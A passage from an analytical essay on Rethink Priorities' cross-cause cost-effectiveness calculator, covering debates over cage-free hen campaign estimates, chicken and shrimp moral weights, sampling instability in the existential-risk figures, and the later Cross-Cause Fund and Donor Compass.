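A year of disabling pain costs more than one DALY because the scale treats it as worse than losing a year of healthy life. The total is about 0.24 DALYs per hen. These are still chicken DALYs, so titotal multiplied them by Rethink Priorities' moral weight for chickens, 0.332:

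25.2 hens × 0.24 DALYs × 0.332 × 1,000 ≈ 2,000 DALYs per $1,000

That is about 100 times the roughly 20 DALYs that a top health charity averts. Disabling pain accounts for nearly 80% of the benefit, so moving its weight from the low end of Duffy's range to the high end raises the estimate from about 1,000 to about 3,000 DALYs.

Michael St. Jules thought that even the top of her range might be too low for a hedonist. He thought the joys of a healthy life are seldom as intense as disabling pain, and that the published weights come mostly from people who value life for more than its pleasures. He would count a year of hurtful pain as at least one DALY and was inclined to count a year of disabling pain as around 50. With those values, titotal's calculation gives about 15,000 DALYs per $1,000.

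Grilo gave even more weight to the worst pain, which the Welfare Footprint Project defines as pain that sufferers normally cannot tolerate for even a few seconds. Duffy's weights imply that about 15 minutes of it cancel out a day of healthy life, whereas Grilo thought less than a second would. He had estimated that a project for more humane shrimp slaughter was 43,500 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, but he showed in the comments on *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare* that Duffy's weights reduced the figure to about 49.

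Laing was sympathetic to Grilo's view of very brief agony but doubted that animals could feel anything like it for long without becoming numb or dissociating. Simnegar answered that people often cope by finding meaning in their suffering, which a chicken presumably cannot do, but neither of them had direct evidence about hens.

### Why the multiples differed

| Estimate | Campaign, DALYs per $1,000 | Health charity, DALYs per $1,000 | Multiple |
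|---|---|---|---|
| CCM defaults | about 710 | 21 | about 35 |
| Duffy's report | 1,132 | 19 | about 60 |
| titotal's replication | 1,996 | 20 | about 100 |
| Grilo | about 15,000 | 10 | about 1,500 |

titotal traced Duffy's lower figure to the hens' lifespans. Her model had caged hens laying for 1.62 years and cage-free hens for 1.19, while the hours of pain came from a source that assumed about one year for both. With the midpoint weights, a caged hen suffers 0.39 DALYs and a cage-free hen 0.15, a difference of 0.24. Spread over the longer lifespans, these become 0.24 and 0.12 per year, a difference of only 0.12. A hen that spends longer in a cage would presumably suffer for longer too, but the model added the time without adding the pain. By titotal's estimate, this reduced the benefit by about 40%.

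Shiller accepted the description but did not fully accept that the team had made an error. The team had assumed that farmers keep caged hens productive for longer by making them moult more often. It could have dropped this assumption or adjusted the hours of pain, but kept both inputs, which was the conservative choice. He couldn't tell whether this was deliberate, because Duffy had written the model and since left. He called titotal's approach sensible. He added that the model assumes farms need 5% more cage-free hens to produce the same number of eggs, but this lowers the benefit by only a few per cent.

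Titotal attributed Grilo's multiple to pain weights about ten times higher than Duffy's and the lack of a discount for future campaigns. Grilo replied that his more recent calculation did include a discount. It counted only a fifth of Šimčikas's average for all chicken campaigns, which came to 8.2 chicken-years per dollar, about a quarter of titotal's figure. But it valued each of those years at 1.8 DALYs, about 30 times as highly as titotal did. At that value, improving a chicken's life for one year would do more good than giving a human an extra year of full health.

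Grilo also used a lower figure for health charities. If GiveWell's top charities save a child's life for about $5,000, and saving that life averts 51 DALYs, they avert about 10 DALYs per $1,000, half of what the CCM assumes. Together, these differences explain the whole gap between his multiple and titotal's.

Nobody explained the CCM's own figure. Its default moral weight for chickens is 0.35 (about 0.44 times an 80% chance of sentience), slightly more than titotal used, so the gap must come from its default range of 160 to 3,600 suffering-years per $1,000. The midpoint of that range is about 1,900, compared with about 3,500 in Duffy's model and 6,000 in titotal's. Titotal called the CCM figure "inexplicable" and suspected that someone had entered the wrong defaults. During their exchange, Shiller had attributed the difference from Duffy's model to small variations in parameters and structure.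 In his reply to the finished replication, Shiller discussed the lifespans and egg yields but not the default range.

### Neuron counts

Chicken campaigns lose their advantage over a top health charity if the same calculation uses neuron counts as moral weights. A human has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 340 times as many as a chicken, which has about 250 million. With this weighting, titotal got 17 DALYs per $1,000 for cage-free campaigns, slightly less than a top health charity achieves. The estimate for campaigns for broilers, chickens raised for meat, fell from 246 to 2.2 DALYs per $1,000.

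David Mathers, who had briefly worked on the Moral Weight Project, knew of no philosopher or scientist who held that more neurons make experiences more intense. He later cautioned that he had not searched properly. Laing thought the lack of known proponents proved little, because researchers mostly ask whether animals feel pain at all, not how much.

The figure of 17 applies only to someone certain that neurons are the right measure. Someone who gives equal credence to neuron counts and Rethink Priorities' weight and averages the two gets a moral weight of about 0.17. At that weight, the campaign averts about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000, 50 times as many as the health charity.

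### After the replication

Rethink Priorities does not appear to have changed the cage-free default in response. The tool gave 714 at the launch and 708 during the debate week, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A list of animal welfare estimates with entries as recent as 2025 gives the figure as 709. Shiller had promised to correct the label but not the number.

Rethink Priorities revised its view of the campaigns when it built a new model for its pooled donation fund. It explained at the fund's launch in May 2026 that each worldview in the model has its own moral weights for animals, so critics can't dispute a single default weight for chickens. The worldviews still use the same estimate of the number of hens per dollar, which Grilo questioned in the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross Cause Fund our first distribution round*.

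Rethink Priorities replied that it had combined two estimates for The Humane League, a charity that runs such campaigns. One, from Animal Charity Evaluators, was 2 to 44 hens per dollar. The other was The Humane League's own figure of 2, which Rethink Priorities raised to allow for hens freed sooner than they would otherwise have been, then cut by 70% because future campaigns would probably achieve less. The result was about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. While checking, the group found that it had published the upper end as 22 and corrected it. It agreed with Grilo that the effect of the next dollar was what mattered, but said the best estimates it could find were of the average effect of past spending.

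Using 10 hens instead of 25.2 in titotal's calculation gives about 800 DALYs per $1,000 for the campaign. Another commenter, AGB, had proposed a similar cut in 2024, because the large funder Open Philanthropy put the value of future campaigns at a fifth of Šimčikas's estimate. AGB's cut gives about 670 DALYs per $1,000. Both results are close to the CCM's default of 714, so the default may be roughly right for new donations, though nobody has shown how Rethink Priorities arrived at it.

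## False precision, the authority of defaults, and what came next

In Dan Keys's illustration of why the CCM's existential risk figures change from run to run, a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. The tool's 150,000 draws then contain 1.5 such cases on average, and the chance that a run contains none at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^150,000 ≈ 0.22

About a third of runs contain exactly one such case, and the rest contain two or more. Keys guessed the probability, but his guess falls within the default range for the small AI misalignment project.

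If every averted extinction were worth the same, the average would typically be off by about 80% of the true value, and reducing that error to 10% would take 10 million draws. The values also differ enormously once a user allows a long future, so Rethink Priorities needed billions of draws.

Vasco Grilo wondered whether the average changed sign because some quantity in a denominator could reach zero, the only cause he had seen in his own simulations. Shiller attributed this to single extreme draws, which can decide the sign of a whole run. If a project backfires in a quarter of the cases where it matters, about a quarter of runs will have a negative average, even though the project does more good than harm. With Keys's figures, and counting only extinction, roughly 58% of runs would result in a benefit, 19% in harm and 22% in no effect.

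Keys suggested splitting the calculation in two. The tool could use all 150,000 draws to estimate the value of avoiding extinction, work out separately how much the project changes the probability of extinction, and then combine the results. Another option was to simulate only the cases in which the project has an effect. Either method would prevent nearly all the draws from coming out as zero, but some instability would remain because a few enormous futures could still dominate the average.

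Agustín Covarrubias promised an update that would let users raise the number of samples into the billions. Michael Dickens tried in his spare time to do without samples, adding exact and numerical methods to his own copy of Squigglepy, the programming library behind the CCM. The exact simplifications were fairly easy, but the numerical methods were much harder because code that accepts any distribution has to handle many special cases. His version passed a wide range of tests, but he had not tried running the CCM on it. Much of the CCM's code assumes that every distribution is a list of samples, and rewriting it would have taken a long time.

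### Errors that more samples cannot fix

A user who knows almost nothing about a quantity still has to choose a range and a distribution shape for it. Rethink Priorities warned that this can create "a false sense of confidence that our ignorance has been properly incorporated". Because extreme values contribute so much to the average, an arbitrary upper bound can greatly affect the result.

The ranges also leave out the possibility that the model itself is wrong. One commenter pointed out that money spent on reducing risk in 2025 is no longer available in 2026, so a lower risk in one year may mean a higher risk in the next. Shiller agreed that some projects, such as a pause, raise later risks, and said that the model could not represent this. Changing the parameters would not add the effect. The overview acknowledged that omissions like this make the range of results too narrow.

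The worry about correlated parameters applies to ordinary projects too. The number of farmed shrimp, for example, may be related to the share a project can reach. A commenter found similar problems in the module for research projects while thinking about which reviews of research The Unjournal, an evaluation service, should commission. Larger improvements are probably easier to detect, for instance, and a funder with more money may be able to move a larger share of it.

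An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an improvement is equally likely to be worth 1 unit or 9, and researchers have a 10% chance of finding the small one and a 50% chance of finding the large one. The expected value of the research is 2.3 units. A model that draws the size and the chance of discovery independently gives 1.5, the average benefit of 5 multiplied by the average chance of 30%. That undervalues the research by about a third, but if the larger improvement were harder to find than the smaller one, the same method would overvalue the research.

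The same commenter asked how anyone would know what to enter for a real research project. Shiller replied that an earlier version had used standard percentage improvements, such as 10% more DALYs per dollar. He was not sure why those percentages had seemed reasonable, but suspected they came from experience with similar projects. He still thought the model useful as a baseline that people could adjust for whatever it left out.

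EdoArad, another commenter, noticed that the tool draws separate samples for each project, even for assumptions the projects share. Suppose one of two chicken campaigns is 10% better in every respect. If both used the same draw for the welfare range, the better campaign would come out ahead in every sample where chickens are sentient and both campaigns succeed. With separate draws from a wide range, it comes out ahead only slightly more often than it falls behind. This doesn't change the averages, or a ranking by expected value, but it makes the comparison look much less certain than it is. EdoArad said the problem might be very minor. Covarrubias replied that the tool had once stored draws to deal with this, and that the aim was to keep variation between runs small. But stable averages would not solve EdoArad's problem, because he wanted to compare projects sample by sample.

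Users also found obvious reporting errors, including a median cost of $1.54 per DALY for cash transfers even though 90% of the samples lay between about $406 and $889.

### Whether disclaimers work

Caleb thought Rethink Priorities underestimated how many people would adopt its default values, "particularly some of the users they most want to influence". He also thought the defaults were far from his own views and from the average view of people in effective altruism who had thought hard about these topics. The team advised users to experiment with the settings, but he found the tool too clunky to play with. He wanted Rethink Priorities to commission values from researchers who could explain them.

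Shiller called this "a fair criticism". The team had failed to agree on authoritative numbers, so it had taken middle positions on controversial questions, such as the thousand-year cutoff. He suggested it might be better to offer several sets of defaults, based on what different people in the community believe, and let users switch between them.

Another reader asked for a public explanation of where each default came from. Shiller liked the idea but said the values were team members' best guesses and that the process behind them "wasn't always principled or systematic". He did not know where the exact numbers for one of the shrimp settings came from, because Duffy had chosen them before she left.

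Some defaults were also hard to replace. OscarD complained that the cage-free template used suffering-years averted per dollar as an input without showing how the team had arrived at its range, and that he could not sensibly choose his own numbers. Shiller explained that the team sometimes entered the results of other research when it could not translate them into the model's own parameters. Users who can't judge an input will probably keep the default despite the disclaimer.

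The case for publishing defaults anyway is that an empty calculator would have helped few people, and that visible numbers gave critics something specific to attack. But Caleb was right about how people would use them. When people compared the CCM with other estimates during the 2024 debate on animal welfare, they used its default figure.

### Who used the results

At the launch, Grilo expected to use the model. By the debate a year later, he had played around with it but was not relying on its results. He wrote that he did not trust the default parameters because the app included no justification for them. His choice is significant because he had examined the tool more closely than almost anyone outside the team and shared its quantitative approach.

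When someone asked which organisations used the CCM, Shiller said that some had looked at it closely and discussed its conclusions with the team, but he could not name them. His answer suggests that organisations were interested in the model, but not that any changed a grant because of it.

The list of animal welfare estimates that gives the cage-free figure as 709 is a spreadsheet with about a dozen of the CCM's results. It probably belongs to Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. Salmen (2023), a researcher there, announced that the group was compiling such a list and asked forum readers for additions. The compilers note beside the cage-free figure that it uses default parameters, which users should adapt to the particular campaign. They recommend the CCM mainly as a guide to the intermediate estimates used in such a calculation.

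The highest CCM figure in the spreadsheet, 6,537 DALYs per $1,000, is for a "speculative" research project to improve an already excellent and well-funded animal project. That is about nine times the figure for the cage-free campaign itself. The entry for shrimp slaughter is 0, compared with 10 at the launch, and the figures for flies and carp are also lower, so Rethink Priorities probably changed some animal settings after the release.

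Another forum user found the CCM valuable because its template makes people consider the chance of doing harm. For the AI Misalignment Megaproject, this user thought the exact figures meant little but was struck that nearly all the risk-averse results were negative. They concluded that it is important to find out whether a project helps or harms. This is close to what Rethink Priorities had hoped for, since the user learned from the structure of the calculation without trusting the numbers.

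### From a calculator to a fund

Rethink Priorities' next tools were for decisions that remain after estimating cost-effectiveness. In 2024 it released the Portfolio Builder, which divides a budget between causes, allowing for diminishing returns, and the Moral Parliament, in which users give weight to several moral views and choose how to settle disagreements between them.

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities combined these ideas in the Cross-Cause Fund, a pooled donation fund that passes money on to other funds in global health, animal welfare and the reduction of global catastrophic risks. The Donor Compass, released with it, uses the same model to recommend a personal allocation. Donors can answer a short quiz or set the inputs in an advanced mode.

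The model first estimates each fund's effects in their own units, such as years of chicken suffering averted, over six periods of time. It then scores every fund under 14 worldviews, which are combinations of moral and empirical beliefs. Leaving aside moral weights and attitudes to risk, the score is

score = sum over the six periods of (impact in the period × weight of the period)

Finally, the model combines the worldviews to divide an assumed budget of $200 million. It allocates the money in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's cost-effectiveness as the fund receives more. Rethink Priorities averages the results of six methods for combining the worldviews, although Duffy spoke of nine in the launch discussion. One method, Nash bargaining, treats the worldviews as parties negotiating a deal.

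This appears to be a new model rather than an update of the CCM. Rethink Priorities says it builds on years of earlier research, but its methodology page does not mention the CCM, and the calculation works differently. The CCM converts everything to DALYs inside each sub-model, whereas the new model applies moral weights afterwards. The same weights therefore apply to all funds within a worldview, which removes at least part of the problem EdoArad raised.

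It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the CCM. The latest sign of upkeep in the forum discussions is Shiller's promise in October 2024 to correct the cage-free label. Rethink Priorities now keeps a public log of changes and errors for the fund and the Donor Compass.

The new model addresses several of the earlier objections. Rethink Priorities publishes its default worldviews, the weight it gives each one and its estimates for every fund, so critics can trace a recommendation to its inputs. The worldviews also go further than Shiller's idea of switchable defaults, because the fund can give weight to several at once. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, ignore everything more than a hundred years away.

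Some worldviews also reduce the influence of extreme results by giving less and less weight to anything above the 97.5th percentile. Rethink Priorities describes the exact threshold as a judgement call. The threshold matters a great deal for rare events. In a simulation like Keys's, where a project helps in one draw out of 100,000, the entire benefit would lie above it.

The model's treatment of the far future remains a problem. A commenter named Clara asked whether the model was very sensitive to the value assigned to the period beyond 500 years, whether zero or any other number, and Duffy confirmed that it could be. Using many worldviews limits the effect on the fund's overall allocation but doesn't make any single worldview less sensitive. Duffy also named the model's assumption of a time of perils as a weakness, since risk might stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly.

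The defaults also have more authority than before. Rethink Priorities could decline to endorse the CCM's default settings, but for the fund it has to choose a set and allocate other people's money accordingly.

### The AI discount

One new default concerns how AI might change the value of other work. Users can set a multiplier for each fund, and Rethink Priorities' default cuts the cost-effectiveness of non-AI funds by 40%. A commenter named Chris doubted that this justified giving 46% of the money to ordinary animal welfare projects, which rapid AI progress might make irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, answered that animal groups could adapt and that AI might help them by making it cheaper to monitor conditions on farms.

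Davis said, when asked, that the 40% figure was an approximation without a rigorous model behind it. He had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and then used his own judgement. He hoped to replace the figure with one from a formal survey or a structured expert panel.

Davis added that raising the discount to 90% would not give much more money to AI work, which is surprising because the change would cut the other funds' cost-effectiveness to a sixth of its previous level. He explained that long shots remain unattractive under cautious worldviews, however poor the alternatives become. Errors in this guess may therefore have little effect on the allocation, but the allocation also depends heavily on choices about attitudes to risk and how to combine worldviews, which are at least as hard to justify as the discount.

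### Team balance and animal weights

Nick Laing admired the work but worried about who had done it. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests, and concluded that half the team had been strong advocates for animals while nobody had a special interest in global health. He thought this mattered because the model involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. He also wanted fuller disclosure of possible conflicts of interest, since Davis had been a manager of the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which was to receive 13% of the money.

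Davis replied that every organisation in effective altruism, including his own, was biased on this question, which was why his organisation published its assumptions. He said that the people Laing listed were not the main contributors. The project leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had begun her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis himself had started a global health charity. He asked Laing to point to specific inputs that favoured one cause. Laing answered that he had taken the names from the team page linked from the fund's website, and that even excellent researchers can reach opposite conclusions when they start from different assumptions.

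Counting people's backgrounds is weak evidence of bias, and Davis was right that a questionable input would be stronger. But publishing the inputs only helps if outsiders have the time and knowledge to check them. The CCM's mislabelled cage-free setting had gone unnoticed until titotal tested it. Laing also felt Rethink Priorities had seemed "pretty impervious to criticism" on the forum. Davis disagreed, pointing to his answer about the AI discount, but apologised for giving that impression. Laing thanked him warmly.

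Grilo questioned the moral weights offered in the Donor Compass quiz. Apart from the option that animals don't matter at all, the lowest option sets a shrimp's moral weight at 0.1% of a human's. But someone might reasonably think that moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons, which would make a shrimp's weight about one millionth of a human's, a thousand times lower than the quiz's lowest nonzero option.

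He proposed letting users raise the neuron ratio to a power between 0 and 2. He estimated that a power of 0.188 would roughly reproduce the welfare ranges in Bob Fischer's book on comparing species and put a shrimp at about 7% of a human. Davis agreed that more low options could be valuable. But the team had simplified the quiz after feedback from early testers, and he recommended the advanced mode to anyone with detailed views. Caleb's warning about defaults applies here too, because many people who take a quiz will choose from the answers it offers.

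Grilo also asked why the model left out ants and termites in the soil. Cage-free campaigns change how much feed hens need, and therefore how much land farmers use, and he estimated that the effect on these insects could be far larger than the effect on the hens. Duffy answered that the team had no framework for treating such side effects equally across all projects. Grilo pointed out that the model includes effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. Duffy replied that researchers had at least developed methods for modelling extinction risk and broadly agreed that reducing it was good, whereas nobody knew whether the campaigns helped or harmed soil animals. Laing would have left out both the effects on soil animals and the effects more than 500 years away.
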